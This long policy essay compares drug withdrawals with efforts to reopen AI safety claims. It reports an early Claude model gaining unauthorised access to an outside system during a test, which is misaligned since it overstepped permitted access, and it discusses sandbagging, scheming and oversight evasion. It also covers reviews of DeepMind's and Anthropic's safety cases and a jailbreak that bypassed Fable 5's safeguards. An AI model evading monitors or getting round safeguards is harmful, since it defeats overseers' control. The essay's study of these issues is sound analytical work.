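Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller it called Vioxx, in 1999. Its main advantage over older painkillers was that it harmed the stomach less. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed this. Patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems as patients on naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

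The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen was protective. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA could not yet order a label change, and it negotiated with Merck for more than a year. In April 2002, the revised label described the heart attacks in its precautions section and also reported the drug's stomach benefits.

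The evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial of whether it prevented growths in the colon, because Merck had not run a trial designed to measure that risk. The colon trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

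David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate covers the drug's whole time on the market, so only some of those cases resulted from the delay after 2000. Peter Jüni and colleagues had already pooled the available trials and concluded that the evidence was strong enough by the end of 2000, when it indicated that the drug slightly more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. Merck disputed their choice of trials.

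Even without the pooled analysis, Merck and the FDA had good reason to doubt the drug in 2000, and most patients could have taken another painkiller. They let the ambiguity count in the drug's favour for four years, much as TEPCO had kept its old tsunami figure while experts disagreed. A placebo-controlled trial with a deadline would have been a better response.

### Rosiglitazone and evidence that weakened

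Regulators acted against rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, on evidence that later looked less convincing. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The nearly 28,000 patients had only 158 heart attacks, and most of the trials had not been designed to count them. If doctors had classified a few cases differently, the result might no longer have been statistically significant.

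GlaxoSmithKline had a more relevant trial, RECORD, which compared rosiglitazone with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients. It found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease. But doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer complained in 2010 that the trial's staff had handled some cases in ways that favoured rosiglitazone.

In July 2010, 12 of the FDA's 33 outside advisers voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, ten voted to restrict it, ten voted to keep it on sale with stronger warnings or no change, and one abstained. On 23 September, the EMA recommended suspending the drug, while the FDA announced that new patients could have it only if other drugs did not control their diabetes.

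The two agencies had essentially the same evidence. The EMA could find no further measure that would reduce the risk enough, while the FDA thought some patients might still benefit. Neither agency had proof of harm, but doctors could prescribe other diabetes drugs, so most patients had little to lose if the agencies acted as a precaution.

The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reclassified the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and their results were close to the original ones. The FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift the prescribing restrictions, and ended the drug's REMS in 2015. Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market.

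RECORD did not prove that rosiglitazone was harmless, because its confidence interval for heart attacks ran from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase, a range that includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate. The re-examination resolved a specific doubt about the trial, and the remaining evidence of harm was too weak to justify the restrictions. The FDA's 2010 decision still seems reasonable, because the agency kept the drug available to patients with few other options and ordered work that could justify reversing the decision. But few doctors went back to prescribing rosiglitazone, so lifting the restrictions did not undo their effect on its use.

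### Natalizumab and patients without alternatives

In November 2004 the FDA granted accelerated approval to natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug that had cut relapses by about two-thirds in trials. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Both had also been taking another multiple sclerosis drug. Doctors soon identified a third case when they re-examined a death they had attributed to a brain tumour.

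These few cases were much stronger evidence than the same number of heart attacks would have been, because PML almost never occurs in people with a healthy immune system. Specialists then examined about 3,000 trial patients for the companies and found no more cases. That implied a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, though the true figure could have been nearly three times as high.

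In March 2006 patients told the FDA's advisers they were willing to accept this risk, and the advisers unanimously supported the drug's return. The FDA allowed it back that June, generally for patients who had not been helped by other treatments or could not take them. Every patient had to join a monitoring programme, and staff had to check for new symptoms before each infusion.

Natalizumab returned to the market unchanged, whereas Boeing had to modify the 737 MAX before it could carry passengers again. The FDA accepted a known risk of a fatal infection because multiple sclerosis can cause severe disability and some patients had no good alternative. It could not have justified the same risk for a painkiller with many substitutes.

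Monitoring also improved the estimate of the risk. By 2012 researchers had counted 212 cases of PML among about 100,000 patients, or roughly 2 in 1,000. The risk was below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 in 1,000 for patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could then use a blood test to help decide who should avoid the drug.

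### Makena and the burden of proof

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. The trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a larger one to test whether they were. The second trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. In that trial, Makena did not significantly reduce births before 35 weeks, or deaths and serious illness among the babies.

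Those results came in 2019, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA granted the hearing in August 2021 and held it in October 2022. It withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

Covis, which owned Makena by then, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and therefore did not invalidate the first result. FDA staff checked this by looking for groups of women in whom the drug might work better. In the first trial, the drug's effect did not differ between Black women and others, or between women whose earlier baby was born before 34 weeks and those whose baby was born later. In the second trial, no group specified in advance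 seemed to benefit.

Covis found an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 of the 1,708 women, but it had chosen the subgroup and a new measure of success after seeing the results. The new measure counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". The analysis was a reason to run another trial, but only weak support for leaving the drug on sale.

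The outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial of Makena had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that the drug reduced premature births. The member who abstained pointed out that nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective either. But US law requires the company to show that its drug works. Another adviser, Dr. Ellenberg, said they were back where they had been before anyone studied the drug.

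The advisers also voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on sale while Covis ran a new trial. Covis thought patients would be more willing to join the trial if the drug was still approved. The patient representative disagreed and said she would find a way to get an approved drug rather than let researchers assign her treatment at random. Some members of the public objected that withdrawal would hurt Black women most, because they have more premature births and the main evidence against the drug came from mostly white women in Europe. Witten, who presided over the hearing, replied that the drug had not been shown to benefit any group and that an ineffective drug could discourage work on better ones.

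Makena's known risks, such as blood clots and allergic reactions, would be acceptable for a drug that prevented serious harm to babies, but the FDA had no demonstrated benefit to weigh against them. Natalizumab was far more dangerous, yet it returned to the market because good evidence showed that it worked.

Many doctors cut back on Makena before the FDA acted, and its use fell by 45% after researchers published the second trial. But an approved drug that probably does nothing still costs money and exposes patients to side effects, and accelerated approval depends on the FDA being able to withdraw the approval if the later study fails.

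Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena because the FDA had already started its case. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, the FDA can use the new procedure on any of four grounds: the company fails to pursue a required study diligently, the study does not confirm the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes it misleadingly. The new procedure does not include a public hearing. The National Law Review explains that the company gets a meeting and can appeal in writing to the Commissioner or a delegate, and that the FDA must invite public comments. The FDA can also apply the procedure to drugs it approved before the law passed (Bloomberg Law's *FDA Can Apply Faster Drug Withdrawal Powers Without New Guidance* (2023)).

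The FDA first used the procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It made its final decision in February 2024, three years after approving the drug. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) counts this as only the third accelerated approval that the agency itself had withdrawn, after Avastin in 2011 and Makena. The FDA withdrew Avastin's approval only for breast cancer, and the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

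### Tavneos and a trial that regulators stopped trusting

Tavneos (avacopan) treats a group of rare diseases that inflame small blood vessels. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one trial, ADVOCATE, of 331 patients. In May 2025 an expert report in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug's developer, ChemoCentryx, described how the company had changed the trial's results. The FDA had not discovered this in its initial review or through its safety monitoring.

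According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the trial's statisticians locked the database on 5 November 2019 and compared the share of patients whose disease was still in remission after a year. Patients on Tavneos did better than those on a standard steroid treatment, but the p-value was 0.1025, above the trial's limit of 0.05. If the drug were no better, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time.

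Two company employees, who could see which treatment each patient had received, then searched for patients who might have been wrongly counted as not in remission. They chose nine, six of them on Tavneos. Before sending the cases to a specialist, they had a statistician confirm that counting five of the Tavneos patients as in remission would make the result statistically significant. The specialist, who did not know the patients' treatments, reclassified those five. The p-value fell to 0.0132, and the company gave the FDA only the new analysis.

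Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but said the changes corrected real errors. That is true of at least one patient, who was misclassified because of a data-entry mistake. But the employees looked mainly for errors that had counted against the drug. Suppose a trial wrongly records five successes as failures and five failures as successes in the same treatment group. If the company corrects only the false failures, the drug's results improve but the data become less accurate overall. The three patients chosen from the comparison group could not have changed the one-year result.

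The FDA contends that no new analysis can rescue the ADVOCATE trial, because each further attempt raises the chance of a false positive and reviewers may be influenced by the results they already know. It was less strict with rosiglitazone, when it ordered a re-examination of the RECORD trial and relied on the outcome. But the Duke researchers who re-examined RECORD had not selected cases to reach a particular result, and the FDA was using their work to check evidence of harm, whereas Amgen needs ADVOCATE to prove that Tavneos works. An independent review of all 331 ADVOCATE patients might still be informative, though it could hardly replace a new trial.

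The FDA also identified 76 cases of liver injury that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused, including eight in which the patient died. It reasoned, as it had with Makena, that such risks could not be justified without a demonstrated benefit. It added that letting a company keep selling its drug while it reanalysed manipulated data would give other companies an incentive to deceive the agency.

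Amgen refused a request to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily (Fierce Pharma, *FDA turns up heat on Amgen, proposing to rescind approval of Tavneos*), so the FDA formally proposed withdrawal in April 2026. In July, Amgen asked for summary judgment or a hearing (Amgen, 2026). To get a hearing, it has to present specific facts that show a genuine dispute. Tavneos stays on the US market until Amgen removes it or the Commissioner orders its removal (FDA, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*).

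Europe moved faster once its review had begun. The EMA learned of the problem in January 2026, and in June its medicines committee recommended revoking Tavneos's authorisation because the benefits were no longer proven to outweigh the risks (EMA (2026)). The European Commission revoked it on 4 August, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026).

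Britain and Canada both set different rules for new patients and for people already taking Tavneos. Britain's medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), suspended the drug for new patients from 1 September but allowed existing patients six more months of supply. It intends to revoke the authorisation on 1 March 2027. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* sets out a similar six-month transition, ending on 22 May 2027. In both countries, doctors are to move patients to other treatments during the transition and keep checking their livers.

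## How accepted AI safety claims have been reopened so far

The United States has no procedure for withdrawing AI models equivalent to the FDA's for drugs, so people have had to improvise ways of reopening AI safety claims. In 2026 outside experts re-examined a Google DeepMind safety case and an Anthropic risk report, but they had no power to require a response. That June the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of what was wrong.

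### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to do so. The first was stealth, meaning it could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans. The second was situational awareness, meaning at least a basic understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

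Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method for safety cases, first reading the case separately and then searching each step of the argument for defeaters. They also built "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

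The reviewers wanted to try out their method, and DeepMind had published a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that they could use. No problem with the model had prompted the review. A developer that published nothing would have avoided this kind of scrutiny.

It is also unclear whether anyone had accepted the case. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of the missing documents matter less than the review suggests, though mistakes in the reasoning still matter.

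The reviewers mainly challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no case studies or data to support the premise, and they found two counter-examples in which ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change that involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

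CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own minimum of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion. Both events were accidents, and unlike a careless engineer, a saboteur has to worry about getting caught beforehand. But they show that a single approved change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a scheming model might not have to hide for long.

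The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak support for the broader claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A deployed model might also have tools and accumulated information that increase what it can do. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not explain whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's approximately 185,000 employees.

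DeepMind also did not specify what would make the case invalid. Under the model card (a document describing the model and its tests), if a model stayed below an alert threshold, DeepMind would assume that any model it developed before the next scheduled tests would too. But the case relied on the model lacking situational awareness, and DeepMind had a commercial reason to increase this ability because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it. The crack limit at Hunterston B served this purpose, for a problem the operator was not trying to increase.

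The review produced recommendations, but DeepMind did not have to revise the case or restrict the model. It appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card. The reviewers acknowledged that developers under commercial pressure would want a faster process. They thought closer cooperation might have helped, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it themselves.

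### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic re-examines its own safety claims more regularly. Its second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. European drug companies report on new medicines at about the same interval. In the section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic made eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice.

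*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also retroactively worsened its assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. A company can evidently reopen its own claims, but Anthropic's safeguard had been weaker than it believed for eleven months before it found the gap.

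METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then gave a second opinion on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

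That doubt is serious because passing a test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably fail. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that 99% of safe models would pass a certain test. If 80% of misaligned models would also pass, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 8%. If only 10% of misaligned models would pass, the estimate falls to about 1%.

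METR's agreement may also not last long. If Anthropic trains a more capable model, it may no longer be able to rely on limited capabilities to prevent harm, even if no accident has happened and every safeguard is still in place. The argument would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found less convincing.

The October review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions. The limited access was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

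METR had earlier accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a survey of model use that was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so this review did change the safety argument, if not the model.

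Experience after release can also support a safety argument, but only if someone is looking for problems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) based its conclusion partly on weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found cybersecurity tests that its earlier search had missed. In one test, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

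The incident happened in a test without the safeguards of a released model, so it does not directly contradict METR's observation about public use. But for about seven months, anyone counting known incidents would have missed it. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In November METR published two assessments based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Nobody can settle whether they had with a simple count, whereas inspectors at Hunterston B could count cracks. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's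 abilities.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was not free to discuss. Readers therefore at least know that part of the argument is missing, which the Japanese public did not know before the Fukushima accident.

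In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside groups can properly verify such claims yet, because companies do not state them in a structured, standardised form that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. METR's reviews partly support this, since METR could point to weak reasoning and missing evidence but had no agreed standard for how much evidence was enough.

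It is also unclear what Anthropic would have to do if a reviewer found the risk too high. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible when the science is this uncertain, but it leaves Anthropic largely to decide how to respond to findings about its own model.

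### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version (Brennan Center, 2026) and had safeguards against misuse for hacking and other dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. The testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

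Anthropic had acknowledged at the release that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. It kept customers' data for 30 days partly to support this monitoring.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to ensure it complied. Otherwise, it would have had to establish every user's nationality at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable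 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases.

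Anthropic's argument is reasonable given the evidence it had seen. The company had openly accepted that narrow jailbreaks might exist, so finding one did not by itself defeat the safety argument. And if other models can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 protects very little. But a method that found only trivial flaws in a demonstration might still be able to find serious ones, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. Anthropic was also assessing a threat to its own product.

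Some critics suspected a political motive. The Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A comment on Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were not seriously worried about Fable 5 and were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked. The dispute makes this suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that OpenAI also seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, which suggests officials had wider worries about advanced models.

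The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard and made further commitments, and the models returned the next day. The safeguard could remove only part of the hazard, since Anthropic suspected that no provider could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Fable 5 therefore returned under conditions and with a reduced risk, much as many drugs do.

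### Comparison with grounding an aircraft

The withdrawal resembled a grounding in its speed and in its effect on every user, but the procedure behind it was very different:

| | Grounding by airworthiness directive | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rules written to correct unsafe aircraft | Export controls, written to restrict foreign access to technology |
| Reasons | The FAA describes the unsafe condition in the directive | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
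| Evidence standard | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | None stated; Anthropic received verbal evidence of a possible bypass |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court can review the order, and operators can propose another way to comply | Anthropic described no appeal procedure and worked with the government to restore access |
| Conditions for return | The FAA specifies inspections, repairs or other changes | A new safeguard and commitments, after 18 days |

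The government departed from aviation practice by giving so little explanation for its decision. Acting before anyone had fully explained the problem was consistent with that practice, since the FAA had done the same with the 787 and was criticized for waiting longer over the 737 MAX.

Officials had a better reason for secrecy than the FAA usually has, because publishing a working jailbreak would help other people use it. But that does not justify withholding the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the safeguard. Officials could also have told the public in general terms what kind of harm they feared and what Anthropic had to change.

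Export law was an awkward basis for the order. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this rule a strained fit for a model's outputs. A user who might ask for a dangerous output has only potential access to something that doesn't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

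The choice of law also distorted the response, because the order covered only foreigners even though an American could use a jailbreak just as easily. The shutdown protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic went further than the order required. An airworthiness directive avoids this problem because it applies to the defective aircraft, whoever is flying it.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Transformer criticised the administration for creating an arbitrary system that acts after the fact. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

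An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before their release. Administration officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) also considers the result a licensing system in practice. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could weaken future safety reviews, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

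## How AI models differ from certified physical products

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That month the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government a standing power to force such withdrawals. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside evaluators would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed".

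Anthropic previously supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because it feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real risks. Amodei doesn't expect the comparison with aircraft to hold indefinitely. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules.

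Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, prefers the comparison with drugs. He said on a podcast in October 2026 that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that he thought AI should face at least that requirement, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). His proposal would make the developer prove that a model is safe before release. When reopening a case, a regulator could then act because that proof had failed, as the FDA did with Makena, without having to prove harm.

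Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes a detailed scheme based on the FAA's type certificates. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. A model that passed would get a document stating its conditions of use and the safety measures required after release. Salvador thinks this is feasible because only a few companies can afford to train such models and they all follow much the same steps. But he lists the requirements and the experiments among the main obstacles, since nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of requirements or test each one reliably.

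### Doubts about an "FDA for AI"

According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it, can see that tests are taking place, and knows most of the harms to look for. Advanced AI doesn't meet several of these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider this an "impossibility result", because better tests and a more settled industry could change it.

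Other critics worry that regulation would favor large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that these companies can afford lawyers and delays that would ruin a start-up or a university laboratory, and that holding back a useful model could slow progress across the economy. Amodei's support is open to suspicion of self-interest, since Anthropic is one of the companies that could afford to comply. His computing threshold would exempt most small developers, though it might cover more of them as the cost of training falls.

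The objection is weaker against reopening than against first approval, because a power to re-examine models in use would mainly affect large companies, which have the most users. But large companies also have the resources to resist, as Amgen did when it kept Tavneos on the US market while contesting the FDA's proposal to withdraw it.

The Cato Institute complains that under the government's 2026 arrangements, nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. This is a good argument against secret standards but a weaker one against Amodei's proposal, which would limit the government to four named risks and include safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

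### A design that keeps changing

A type certificate covers one design, so the FAA knows which aircraft a directive applies to. An AI model's design is less stable, because its developer may retrain it or change its standing instructions, and customers connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk, which makes it hard to decide when a modified system needs a new approval.

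The risk can also change while the model stays the same. A model can often do more if the software around it lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times or keep a memory of earlier work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ computing operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation in use. The legal thresholds it surveys count only training computation. The evidence in an accepted safety case can therefore go out of date without any event that obliges the developer to report it, which makes the case harder to reopen.

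The FDA has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, since their makers want to keep improving them after approval. It lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes as a set of modifications approved in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan sets out the changes the company intends to make, the method it will use to develop and check them, and an assessment of their effects. The company needs no new application for a change the plan covers, but some other modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

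Suppose a company sells software that detects lung tumours on scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from a new scanner, provided the software still detects 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the company wanted the software to diagnose pneumonia too, it would have to apply again.

A developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan. It might allow new standing instructions and small rounds of retraining if the model passes the same tests again, but require a new safety case before the model gets access to bank accounts. The imaginary developer in Buhl and colleagues' paper made similar allowances. Because a regulator can accept a range of versions and reopen the case when the model leaves that range, the lack of a fixed design is not a decisive objection.

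Changes are still easier to check in the medical precedent, where the company can test each one against a single task. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and customers may add tools the developer never sees. A change plan could also allow 20 changes that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews to catch this problem, and a change plan for AI would need an equivalent check.

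### One flaw in every copy

In the invented ACME fleet, the FAA could expect about one burned-through control box a year, so it had some time to act after the first. If an AI model does 50 million tasks a day and a flaw causes harm in one of every 10 million, we would expect about five harmful cases on the first day. There could be many more if people learn to trigger the flaw deliberately.

This weakens the case for the FAA's practice of letting a fleet fly while it calculates a deadline for the fix from the expected number of deaths. But it makes reopening a safety case easier to justify. Every copy of the same model version has the same parameters, so one well-documented failure is good evidence about all of them, as it was for the A320's software. There would seldom be any dispute about whether a defect meets the FAA's requirement that it probably exist in other products of the same design.

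However, copies of a model with identical parameters can pose different risks. A copy that can send emails and run programs can do damage that a copy in a simple chat window can't. Carpenter and Ezell note that such differences make it hard to combine evidence from different systems, whereas the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same molecule. A finding about a model therefore has to specify the tools and instructions the model had at the time.

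### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change it for everyone within hours. Regulators of aircraft and drugs almost never have this advantage. This speed makes it less risky to act on weak evidence, because the provider can reverse a mistaken restriction just as quickly.

Grounding and withdrawal are weaker precedents for open-weight models than for any other kind of AI. In 1937, a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. Salvador recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Inspectors could not recover every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

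Safeguards inside the model may not last either. Ansari concludes that users can remove them by fine-tuning (additional training), although controls on the platforms where people run the model can survive. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out worked as a safeguard, but not necessarily after fine-tuning.

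Nobody can rely on correcting a mistake after a developer publishes a model's weights, so the best response is to ask for more evidence beforehand. That doesn't help with models already published. A provider may also lose control of a hosted model. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit safely on a company's shelf, but someone may steal a model's weights even if the developer never releases it.

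### No defined use and no agreed count of harm

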